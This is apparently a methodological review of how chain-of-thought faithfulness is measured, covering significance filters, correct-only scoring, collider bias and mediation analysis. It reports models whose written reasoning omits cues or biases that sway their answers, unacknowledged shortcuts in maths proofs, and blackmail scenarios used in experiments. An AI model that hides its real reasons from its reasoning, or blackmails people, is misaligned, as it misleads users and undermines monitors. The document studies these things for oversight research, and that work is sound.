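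Bürger and colleagues examine these problems for their own version of the score. They also split their samples, but each part has 1,000 runs per arm, so the bias from taking a ratio is small and the cap matters only when the true score is close to 100%. The biases that remain after splitting are much larger with OpenAI's 12 runs per arm. Averaged over every possible outcome of those runs, the score is about 45% for the weak item and about 71% for the running example, while the true value is 80% for both. The significance rule without splitting also gives roughly 71% for the running example, so splitting helps mainly with weak items.

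Larger samples are the direct remedy, but they require a lot of computation. Bürger and colleagues calculate that sampling every condition in full for one of their medical datasets would take about 23 million chains of thought. They instead first run 200 samples without each attribute and discard cases where the estimated effect is under 3 points, which usually reduces computation by a factor of two to five. However, this first stage has up to a 9% chance of discarding a case whose true effect is exactly at their 8-point threshold.

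An evaluator can also use all the runs for both purposes and correct the estimate afterwards. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) finds the true effect for which the observed estimate would be the median among estimates that pass the test. For a surviving estimate of 0.30 in the example above, this gives about 0.17. Van Zwet and Cator prefer to shrink estimates towards zero based on how large effects usually are, which works only if the assumed distribution of effects is right. In simulations, *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) found that uncorrected estimates were extremely biased when the true effect was near zero, and that methods that add randomness to the selection step had the lowest error. These methods correct the effect, so an evaluator would still have to carry the correction through to R and the capped ratio.

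Splitting the runs and applying the 1.96 threshold also solve separate problems. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) select items with a positive estimated effect on 60% of the runs and score them on the rest, without applying a significance threshold. The split stops the selection runs from inflating the scores, but about half of the items with no true effect will still be selected.

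### Which items survive

Even a perfect correction for noise would not determine which items the score describes. Under a significance rule, that depends partly on the evaluator's budget for runs. The running example's 30-point effect passes only about half the time with 18 runs per arm, but an effect of about 4 points would pass as often with 1,000 runs per arm. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same rule to the same model and score different sets of items because one did more runs.

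Bürger and colleagues avoid this by requiring an estimated effect of more than 8 points, whatever its statistical significance. They argue that a significant effect can still be too small to give a stable score. A fixed threshold means the same thing at any sample size, but it needs many runs to screen out cues with no effect. Such a cue can pass up to 14% of the time with 100 runs per arm, but at most about 0.02% of the time with 1,000.

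An August 2026 replication shows how few items can survive OpenAI's procedure. The researchers ran hint tests on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The test questions were AIME competition maths problems, GPQA science questions, and problems from the MATH set. The researchers resampled the runs 100 times and applied the filter to each resample.

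| Test | Model size | Items | Average share eligible | Eligible in every resample | Never eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7B | 90 | 20% | 9 | 54 |
| AIME | 14B | 90 | 19% | 7 | 62 |
| AIME | 32B | 90 | 24% | 15 | 60 |
| GPQA | 7B | 445 | 17% | 24 | 252 |
| GPQA | 14B | 445 | 16% | 31 | 288 |
| GPQA | 32B | 445 | 16% | 26 | 289 |
| MATH | 7B | 500 | 5% | 2 | 437 |
| MATH | 14B | 500 | 3% | 4 | 461 |
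| MATH | 32B | 500 | 3% | 6 | 461 |

On AIME, a typical score would be based on about 20 problems. MATH has more than five times as many problems but yields about the same number of eligible items. That is only 3% to 5% of its problems, which would fall below OpenAI's reporting threshold. The models probably solve most MATH problems unaided, which leaves a hint little room to change the answer.

Many items are eligible in some resamples but not in others. For the 7B model on GPQA, 169 items are sometimes eligible and only 24 always are. These figures somewhat overstate the instability, because resampling adds some noise and an item counts as sometimes eligible even if it passes only once in 100 resamples. Still, a second run of the same test would score a noticeably different set of questions. Bürger and colleagues guard against this by withholding the score for any attribute that has too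 few eligible cases in more than 10% of resamples.

The surviving items also differ between models, because a cue that sways one model may not sway another. Training can also change which items survive for a single model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason in fewer tokens and tested whether they still disclosed cues. One cue told the model that doctors most often diagnose a given option. Its average effect on Olmo3-7B-Think was 25 points before training and 39 points after one form of training, so the scores before and after probably cover different questions. Another version of the same model had no score for this cue because no items were eligible. A cue about colleagues' opinions moved that version by 35 points, more than it moved any other version, so the missing score can't mean that such cues don't affect it.

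Their finding that disclosure mostly survives this training is better supported for the cues about a user's preferences, where the average effect stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's in 22 of 26 comparisons. Similar averages make it more likely, but don't guarantee, that the scores cover similar items. Scoring both models on the same items would settle the question.

### Searching for unmentioned biases

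Researchers also use significance tests to discover influences they hadn't thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline to find attributes that affect a model's decisions but aren't cited as reasons in its chain of thought. They applied it to seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions tasks.

Without access to the tested model's answers, a language model first reads 30 example applications and proposes attributes that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. For each attribute, the pipeline writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that attribute, and another model rejects attributes whose versions differ in other ways. The tested model then decides on each version once.

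The pipeline uses McNemar's test, which counts only discordant pairs, where the model accepts one version and rejects the other. If the attribute has no effect, the model should accept each version in about half of these pairs. To limit false positives, the pipeline divides the 5% significance level by the number of attributes it tests.

The pipeline tests attributes in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. It stops early if the evidence is already strong, using a stricter threshold at early stages to account for repeated testing. It also abandons an attribute if the chance of eventually reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules save about a third of the computation. Finally, the pipeline drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of discordant pairs, and lists the rest as unmentioned biases.

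The lists contain 52 biases in total, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the discordant pairs.

Such a list contains the attributes that someone proposed, that passed the quality check, that the model seldom cited, and whose effects were large enough for the test to detect. It isn't an estimate of how many hidden biases a model has or how large they are. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests suppress borderline findings. That reasoning holds for the number of biases, but the winner's curse suggests that the listed effect sizes are, on average, too large.

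The size of the overestimate depends on the power of the test. Suppose the pipeline tests 1,600 pairs at a significance level of 0.001 and 20% of the pairs are discordant. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that it would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. It would have about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 3.1 points, the median on their lists, and when it did, the estimate would average about 4.4 points. The observed share of discordant pairs ranged from 5% to 20%, so this example is close to the worst case.

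One of their checks suggests that the list is a poor guide to effect size. They regenerated the application pairs for nine hiring attributes three times and ran them all on Gemma 3 12B, without early stopping. The four attributes that the pipeline had previously flagged had an average effect of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the five it hadn't flagged. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier flags came from other models, but the unflagged attributes, which included education level and willingness to relocate, clearly had an effect.

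The 30% limit on citations can also misclassify influences that the model discloses, because some discordant pairs arise by chance. Suppose 20 in every 100 pairs are discordant, with 12 favouring one version and 8 the other. The attribute might have caused only 4 of them. If the model cited the attribute in those 4 and in none of the rest, its citation rate would be 20%, and the pipeline would list a fully disclosed influence as unmentioned. Chance discordance can't explain the clearest results, however. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6 points more often for applicants from an ethnic minority and cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of discordant pairs. Even if 20% of pairs were discordant, the net effect would account for 30% of them, far more than the 1.7% in which the model cited ethnicity.

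An attribute can be missing from the list for several reasons, most of which don't mean that the model ignores it. Across six of the models, 83% of the missing attributes were left out because the model cited them too often, and 17% because their effects weren't significant. Grok 4.1 Fast has no listed biases in university admissions, mostly because it discusses applicants' demographics openly. The pipeline dropped 87% of the attributes in that task before testing because the model already cited them.

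The pipeline can also miss a bias by chance. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time, biases for English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice. To test sensitivity, they also instructed a model to apply a hidden bias, which the pipeline detected in 34 of 40 cases. But those instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, so the high detection rate is weak evidence that the pipeline would detect much smaller biases. It would usually miss an effect of 2 points.

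## Conditioning on correct or matching answers

Significance filters choose items by how strongly a cue moves the model. Other studies choose cases by the model's answers. Some score only the cases the model got right, and others score only those where it gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

### The reasons for the two rules

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. For n = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct, but its chain of thought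 contains no such examination. The researchers scored only correct answers because a bad step in a wrong solution may be an honest mistake.

The agreement rule, which requires the model to give the same answer with and without reasoning, comes from *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). They collect a chain of thought, adjust the model's parameters to make one of its sentences much less likely, and ask the question again without letting the model reason. If doing this to any sentence changes the direct answer, the chain counts as faithful. The test makes sense only when the original answers match. If the model answers "yes" directly but "no" after reasoning, a change in the direct answer is weak evidence about the reasoning that led to "no". *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* adopts the same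 rule so that accuracy gains from reasoning don't affect its faithfulness score.

The agreement rule selects questions on which reasoning made no difference to the answer. It doesn't select directly for accuracy, because matching answers can both be wrong. In Tutek and colleagues' data, the small model Phi-3 answered 61% of sports questions correctly without a chain of thought and 79% with one, so its two answers differed on at least 18% of the questions. The rule drops all of those. People who monitor chains of thought have good reason to care about these questions, but scoring them wouldn't help, because the test has no clear meaning when the two answers differ.

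Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to flips where the model did not acknowledge the hint. Under the agreement rule, they kept only the flips where the model also gave the hinted answer without writing any reasoning, so their result describes a narrow group of cases.

### An exact expression for the gap

Researchers can often compare a correct-only score with a score for all cases. Pan and Pan derive the difference between the two in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. Their test edits a task and checks whether the model gives the right new answer, which they call compliance. For example, a task might set S1 = 4, S2 = S1 + 3 and S3 = S2 × 2, and ask for S3, which is 14. If an edit sets S2 to 10, the right new answer is 20.

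Let C be 1 if the model answers the original task correctly and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if it complies and 0 otherwise. The all-case score is the average of K, written E[K]. The correct-only score is the share of correct cases that comply, E[KC]/E[C], because K × C is 1 only when both are. The difference is

E[KC]/E[C] − E[K] = (E[KC] − E[K]E[C])/E[C] = Cov(K, C)/P(C = 1).

The covariance, Cov(K, C), is positive if compliance and correctness occur together more often than if they were independent. P(C = 1) is the model's accuracy. The identity is algebraic, so it holds regardless of why compliance and correctness are related, and it also works for any other yes-or-no score and filter.

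The same difference can also be written as

(1 − accuracy) × (compliance when correct − compliance when wrong),

which shows why the filter is a problem for comparing models. Suppose two models each comply in 50% of all cases, and each complies 20 percentage points more often when its original answer is correct. With an accuracy of 50%, a model's correct-only score is 60%. With an accuracy of 90%, it is 52%. The less accurate model looks more faithful even though the two comply equally often.

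The gap can be larger when people judge the chains of thought. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues counted the labels in the released data:

| Original answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 86.4% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 54.7% |
| All | 963 | 340 | 73.9% |

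Keeping only correct answers would raise the score by 12.5 points. Part of this increase may arise because the experts counted chains that skip steps or contradict themselves as unfaithful, and such chains are also more likely to end in a wrong answer. The dataset's documentation originally swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. An analyst who relied on it would have calculated a correct-only score of 54.7% and concluded that the filter lowers the score by 19 points.

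### Difficulty and shortcuts

Compliance and correctness can be correlated because both depend on task difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and compliance is unrelated to correctness among tasks of the same difficulty.

| Tasks | Correct | Comply | Correct and comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| 100 hard | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| All 200 | 120 | 120 | 84 |

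The all-case score is 120/200 = 60%, and the correct-only score is 84/120 = 70%. Keeping only correct answers raises the score by 10 percentage points because three quarters of them come from easy tasks, where the model complies more often.

A shortcut can produce a gap even if all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose the model follows its written reasoning on half of 100 tasks. Independently, half of the tasks contain a clue that lets the model get the original answer without reasoning. The model always answers correctly if it follows its reasoning or has a clue, and always fails otherwise. An edit makes the clue outdated, so the model complies only when it follows its reasoning.

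| Follows its reasoning | Has a shortcut | Cases | Correct | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| No | No | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The all-case score is 50%, and the correct-only score is 50/75 = 67%. Reasoning and shortcuts are unrelated across the 100 tasks, but among the correct answers, a shortcut is present in half of the cases with reasoning and in every case without it. Statisticians call this collider bias. Correctness is a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and selecting on a collider creates an association between its causes.

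More shortcuts can shrink the gap. If none of the tasks had a shortcut, the only correct answers would be the 50 that came from reasoning, and the correct-only score would be 100%. Shortcuts bring the score closer to 50% by adding correct answers that don't comply. The practical difference between the two causes is that comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the gap in the first example but not in the second.

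### The experiment on arithmetic graphs

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic graphs, which are sets of integer operations where later steps use the results of earlier ones. A program replays each graph after an edit, so the right new answer is known even when the model got the original task wrong. The model sees the original and the edited task in separate prompts. Four models from two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, made some mistakes on the original tasks:

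| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | All cases | Correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

GLM-5.3 complied on 299 of the 515 tasks it had answered correctly and 208 of the 485 it had answered wrongly. The covariance is therefore 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing it by the accuracy of 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 points. The gaps for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 could be due to chance. Pooling all four models gives strong evidence of a positive association, which remains statistically significant without GLM-5.3. Two other models answered every original task correctly, so their gap was zero by definition.

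The experiment is good evidence that the filter changes the score on these tasks, but weaker evidence about chain-of-thought faithfulness in general, because complying here means solving a second, very similar problem. If some graphs are harder for a model than others, it will tend to pass or fail both versions, so a positive covariance is unsurprising. Acknowledging a cue is a different kind of outcome, and its covariance with correctness could be positive or negative.

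Pan and Pan grouped the tasks by the number of operations an edit could target, to see how much of the gap is associated with difficulty. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% (interval 27% to 69%) of GLM-5.3's gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points arise among tasks with the same number of operations and remain unexplained.

The 42.8% is an association, and it depends on how one measures difficulty. Grouping the same tasks by how far the edit moves the answer accounts for only 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. As it rises from 1 to 11, accuracy falls steadily from 75% to 30%, but compliance falls from 92% to 32% and then recovers to 55%. Compliance may recover because an edit supplies an intermediate value, which lets the model skip some of the work on a long graph.

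The experiment doesn't test the collider account. The tasks included a suggested answer that was correct about 70% of the time, but the researchers detected no shortcut use under neutral wording. Their detector flags a case only if the model gives the suggested answer and either mentions the suggestion or gets the task wrong. It would miss a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it, so shortcuts may still have contributed to the gap.

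In a separate small probe, the prompt told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a stated "definitive" value that was wrong, and the model gave that value in all 12 cases. In one representative case, it worked out the correct answer in its chain of thought and then gave the stated value instead. A correct-only score would exclude this clear mismatch between reasoning and answer, along with the other 11 cases.

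### When the filter reverses a ranking

Counting only correct answers changes the order of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest all-case score but drops to third, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3. The top three correct-only scores are within a point of each other, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's has a standard error of about 4 points, so this is not evidence of a real reversal. It does show that the filter can erase a lead of 3 to 5 points.

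Pan and Pan work out when filtering would reverse the ranking of two models, assuming that a model complies only when it follows its reasoning. They divide each model's accuracy when it follows its reasoning by its accuracy when it doesn't. If this ratio is large, the filter mostly keeps cases where the model follows its reasoning. The model with the lower score on all cases overtakes the other if its ratio is larger by a factor that outweighs the other model's higher odds of following its reasoning.

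They illustrate this with a simulation of two hypothetical models. Model F follows its reasoning in 45% of cases and has a shortcut in 90%. Model G follows its reasoning in 70% of cases and has a shortcut in 1%. G scores higher across all cases (0.700 versus 0.450), but F scores higher when only correct answers are counted (0.504 versus 0.308).

The simulation makes the extreme assumption that reasoning without a shortcut leads to the correct answer only 0.1% of the time. Under these settings, model G answers about 2.5% of tasks correctly, so its correct-only score describes one case in 40. Pan and Pan also kept G fixed and tried 39,999 alternatives to F, about 41% of which reversed the ranking. When they raised the success rate of reasoning without a shortcut from 0.1% to 5%, this share fell to 3.6%, and at 10% only three alternatives reversed the ranking. Shortcuts can therefore reverse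 large differences, but probably rarely do. Reversing a small difference requires only that the two models differ in accuracy, as in the example where equally compliant models scored 60% and 52%.

### Which cases published studies count

Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and recorded which cases each analysis counts. They identify two analyses that keep only correct answers, the Putnam study and part of *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). *Thought Anchors* measures how much each sentence in a chain of thought matters, and it uses only correct chains for one set of general-knowledge questions. For its mathematics problems, it uses one correct and one incorrect chain from each of ten problems, so half the chains are correct regardless of the model's accuracy.

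Other papers in the review select cases differently. Tutek and colleagues require matching answers, and Chen and colleagues (2025) require the answer to flip. Some papers filter for correctness only when they build a benchmark or choose training examples, which doesn't restrict the cases in the final score. Several, including Lanham and colleagues' paper, average over correct and incorrect answers. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so we can't tell from their review how common correct-only scoring is in the field.

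Of the 215 problems in the Putnam study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 172 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 81, so filtering for correct answers leaves at least 91 problems that count towards R1's score but not V3's. This difference matters because shortcuts are concentrated in certain problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues re-ran problems on which they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% overall.

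For all three developers tested, the study found fewer shortcuts in reasoning models than in non-reasoning models, with a gap of about 17 points. Because the study looked only at correct solutions, this gap could understate the difference if the extra problems that reasoning models solve are harder and lead to more shortcuts. Comparing each pair of models on the problems both solved would test this. Looking only at correct solutions doesn't affect the study's main claim, that such solutions sometimes contain unacknowledged shortcuts.

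Counting every case removes the selection, but the score may still depend on accuracy. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied a measure of how much a model depends on its chain of thought to reach its answer, averaged over whole datasets without filtering for correctness. After they adjusted the measure for models' preferences for particular answer letters, accuracy still accounted for 74% of its variation.

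### Requiring a correct answer before the cue

A study can also require that the model was correct before it saw the cue. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages. They added a sentence saying, for example, that an expert had chosen a wrong option. The models answered without a chain of thought, so the study measures how often they follow cues, not whether they disclose them. The main score counts only questions the model answered correctly without the cue, because a model that was already wrong might have picked the named option anyway.

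| Model | Accuracy without a cue | Chose the named option, all questions | Chose it, questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 21.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.4% | 33.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 47.0% | 27.5% |

The rule reverses the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.4. On questions that GPT-5.4 had answered wrongly without a cue, it chose the option named by the cue about 31% of the time. In some of those cases it had probably chosen the same wrong option before the cue, so dropping them is correct. But in others the cue may have moved the model from one wrong option to another, which is also an effect of the cue. Claude's scores are less certain because 11% of its cued responses were invalid and weren't counted.

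The rule also gives each model its own set of questions, as flip weights do, and those questions differ in difficulty. Ravikiran and Vohra measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other three models answered it correctly. They found that models switched to the named option on 6.6% of easy English questions and 27.8% of hard ones. A model that answers more hard questions correctly is scored on more of them, so the rule can make a more capable model look easier to sway.

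The rule does much less harm to comparisons between cues. Models switched to the named option 41.1% of the time when the cue attributed it to an expert and 12.5% when the cue attributed it to a majority of people. Whether a question is eligible depends almost entirely on the uncued answer, which is the same for both cues, and both cues name the same wrong option. The two percentages therefore describe the same cases, apart from a few invalid responses. Some switches happen by chance, but these should be about equally common with either cue, so they can't explain the 29-point difference.

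Filtering on the model's original answer is also harmless when almost all the answers are correct, or when the outcome is unrelated to correctness. Sometimes only the correct cases matter. For example, a tutoring service that checks every answer and shows students only the correct solutions needs to know how often the reasoning in those solutions is faithful. The correct-only score is the right estimand for that purpose, because the all-case score would include solutions that no student will see.

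## How much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning

An acknowledgment rate measures how often a chain of thought acknowledges a cue, but not how the cue affected the answer. When the professor's opinion changes an answer from "Mississippian" to "Hohokam", the model may have written an argument for "Hohokam" and followed it. The cue's effect then passed through the text, and a reader who found the flaw in the argument could correct the answer. The model may instead have written the same argument it would have written without the opinion and then given the professor's answer anyway, in which case the text played no part in the change.

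Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics used to separate these two routes. The intermediate step, here the chain of thought, is called the mediator. Robins and Greenland defined the main quantities in 1992, and Pearl gave them their usual names in 2001.

### Crossing prompts with chains of thought

The experimenter samples one chain of thought from the prompt without the cue and another from the prompt with it, then pastes each chain into each prompt and lets the model give only a final answer. Repeating this with many chains gives the probability of the hinted answer in four combinations. Suppose the running example comes out like this:

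| | Reasoning written without the cue | Reasoning written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the cue | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The 0.30 and 0.60 are p0 and p1. The other two combinations never occur in ordinary use, so the experimenter has to construct them.

Let M(0) and M(1) be the chains the model writes without and with the cue. Let Y(1, M(0)) be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer when the prompt contains the cue but the chain was written without it, and 0 otherwise. Define the other combinations in the same way. The natural direct effect is the average change from adding the cue to the prompt while keeping the chain written without it, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. The natural indirect effect is the average change from switching to the chain written with the cue while leaving the cue out of the prompt, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0,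 M(0)), which is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

These add up to 0.25, while the total effect is 0.30. A complete split has to measure one of the two effects after the other change has already happened, and there are two ways to do this:

0.30 = (0.35 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.05 direct + 0.25 indirect

0.30 = (0.60 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10 direct + 0.20 indirect

The difference between 0.25 and 0.20 is the interaction, 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.05. It is the extra effect that appears when the cue is in the prompt and has also influenced the reasoning, perhaps because an argument for "Hohokam" is more persuasive next to a professor's endorsement. The share of the effect that passes through the text is 67% without the interaction and 83% with it. The 0.20 is how far the cued reasoning would sway a model that never saw the cue. The 0.25 is how much of the effect would disappear if the model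 had finished its reasoning before the cue arrived.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the probability of the cued answer is 0.10 with neither the cue nor the cued reasoning, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.95 with both. The indirect effect is then 80 percentage points without the cue in the prompt and 5 points with it. A study that reported only one of these would mislead readers about how much the written reasoning matters.

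Small interactions are hard to measure. With 100 separate runs per combination, the standard error of the 5-point interaction would be about 10 points. Researchers who can read the model's probability for each answer avoid the part of this error that comes from sampling answers.

A controlled direct effect is simpler. It is the effect of adding the cue when the reasoning is fixed to the same chosen text in every run. The result depends on that text, since a cue may have no effect after a chain that ends "so it is clearly Mississippian" and a large effect after one that ends undecided. The natural direct effect is the average of these controlled effects over the chains that the model writes without the cue. Standard mediation theory has no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator blocks the indirect path. Some papers on language models use "controlled indirect effect" to mean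 the effect of replacing one given text with another.

### Assumptions that the experimenter can enforce

Natural effects have a poor reputation in medicine because they depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure partly by helping patients sleep. Its natural direct effect depends on the blood pressure a patient would have if she took the drug but slept as she would have without it. Researchers can't observe this in any trial, so they compare patients who slept well with patients who slept badly. They must assume that they have measured everything that affects both sleep and blood pressure, such as stress, and that the drug changes none of these factors.

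With a language model, the experimenter can produce the missing case by pasting the uncued chain into the cued prompt. The answer then depends only on the prompt, the text and the random numbers used to sample it. If the experimenter draws those numbers afresh, no hidden factor can have shaped both the chain and the answer. It follows that

Pr(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = sum over chains c of Pr(c | no cue) × Pr(hinted answer | cue, c),

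and ordinary sampling can estimate both factors. The formula doesn't depend on how the sampler links the two arms. More runs therefore bring natural effects closer to a single value, whereas separate runs leave causal recall within a range.

The experimenter still has to decide what counts as the chain of thought. As a model writes, it stores internal states for every token, and those states reflect the prompt as well as the words. Pasting a chain into another prompt makes the model compute the states again, so any influence carried by the original states but not the words counts as direct. *CASE* instead stops the answer from attending to the prompt but keeps the states formed while the prompt was in view, and it treats whatever they carry as passing through the chain. Counting only the words is better for judging oversight, because a person who monitors the model reads only the words.

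### Problems with transplanted reasoning

When the cue is a professor's opinion, a chain of thought that discusses that opinion makes little sense in a prompt that doesn't mention it. Experimenters therefore tend to transplant only chains that never mention the cue, so their results apply only to such chains.

A small effect from text inserted from elsewhere may understate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose their secrets. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the chain of thought, using sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. On average these barely changed how often the model went through with the act, and models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit. When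 the researchers instead resampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, eliminating the behaviour entirely for some targets.

Choosing which chains to transplant can bias the result upwards. Suppose the 0.50 in the table is an average of 75% for cued chains that had led to the hinted answer and 12.5% for those that had not (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50). Transplanting only the chains that had led to the hinted answer would raise the rate from 30% to 75%, and this apparent indirect effect of 45 points would be larger than the cue's total effect. Macar and colleagues hand-picked one chain per question, always one that ended in the hinted answer. Their experiment is good evidence that silent chains can carry a cue's influence, but it doesn't estimate the average share that chains carry.

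A large indirect effect also doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Many chains end with a sentence such as "So the answer is Hohokam". A model that chose "Hohokam" at the outset and then wrote a justification would still show strong mediation, because its final answer copies the last line. But the last line alone can't account for Macar and colleagues' result, because the rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they pasted in more of each chain. They also found that the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, a difference that a reader couldn't detect from a single chain.

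### From changed questions to silent hints

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) introduced mediation analysis to the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness. They changed the question itself instead of adding a cue. For example, one question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and replacing Vulcan with Neptune changes the correct answer. The direct effect is the loss of accuracy when the model sees the altered question with the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the loss of accuracy when it sees the original question with reasoning about the altered one.

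For the largest models, they used chains that the same model had written. They also tested twelve models on chains written by GPT-4. ChatGPT appears in both sets of results, which allows a comparison (all effects are in points of accuracy):

| Task | Indirect, own chains | Direct, own chains | Indirect, GPT-4's chains | Direct, GPT-4's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
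| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

On StrategyQA, ChatGPT seems to depend more on the written reasoning than on the question when it wrote that reasoning itself, but more on the question when GPT-4 wrote it.

The size of the indirect effect is also hard to interpret. On GSM8K, it was 21 points for GPT-4 and 56 for ChatGPT. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged the transplanted steps to be wrong and then wrote correct ones. A model asked about Vulcan should ignore an argument about Neptune, so a low indirect effect can reflect competence. This problem is smaller for cues because the question stays the same and the cued chain is at least an attempt to answer it.

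Zaman and Srivastava applied mediation analysis to cues in December 2025. They gave three small models questions from three datasets (2,376, 500 and 229 questions), with a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. For the mediation analysis, they used only chains that contained no cue-related words, such as "professor". For each item, they recorded the model's probability for the cued answer with the original prompt and chain, then with only the cue added, and then with only the chain replaced by the one written with the cue present. The changes from the first probability to the second and third give the natural direct and indirect effects, respectively. They didn't measure the probability with both changes, so they can't estimate the interaction between the cue and the chain.

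With the professor cue, every estimated indirect effect differed from zero, for all three models on all three datasets. The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied across models, datasets and cues. The direct effect was clearly larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. Most of the effect was direct when a metadata tag revealed the answer, but most of it passed through the text when black squares marked the hinted option. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, chains written with the metadata tag made the hinted answer less likely when transplanted, so the text counteracted the cue.

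This is solid evidence that a chain of thought can omit a cue without being decoration added after the decision. It is weaker evidence about how large the mediated share usually is. Chains without cue-related words can also be rare. Zaman and Srivastava had to drop Qwen-3-32B on one dataset because every chain contained such words, even though their judge had found no acknowledgment in 55 of the model's 84 flips. The judge found only 31% of the acknowledgments that human annotators found, but the word filter makes that less of a problem for the mediation results.

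### What edit tests estimate

Most tests that alter the chain of thought hold the prompt fixed and compare the model's own chain with some other text. They therefore estimate a controlled effect of the text, although they are often described as measuring mediation. There may be no cue in these tests whose effect could be split into a part that passes through the written reasoning and a part that doesn't.

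| Test | What the experimenter changes | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Removes the rest of the chain after some sentence | The removed text, given what came before |
| Filler text | Replaces the chain with dots | All of the content, plus any change in format and length |
| Inserted mistake, model continues | Adds an error and lets the model go on | The error, after any repairs |
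| Inserted mistakes, immediate answer | Corrupts the chain and asks for the answer | Reading the corrupted text instead of the original |
| Cue added, chain kept | Changes only the prompt | The direct effect of the cue |
| Transplant | Puts a cued chain into the uncued prompt | The indirect effect of the cue |

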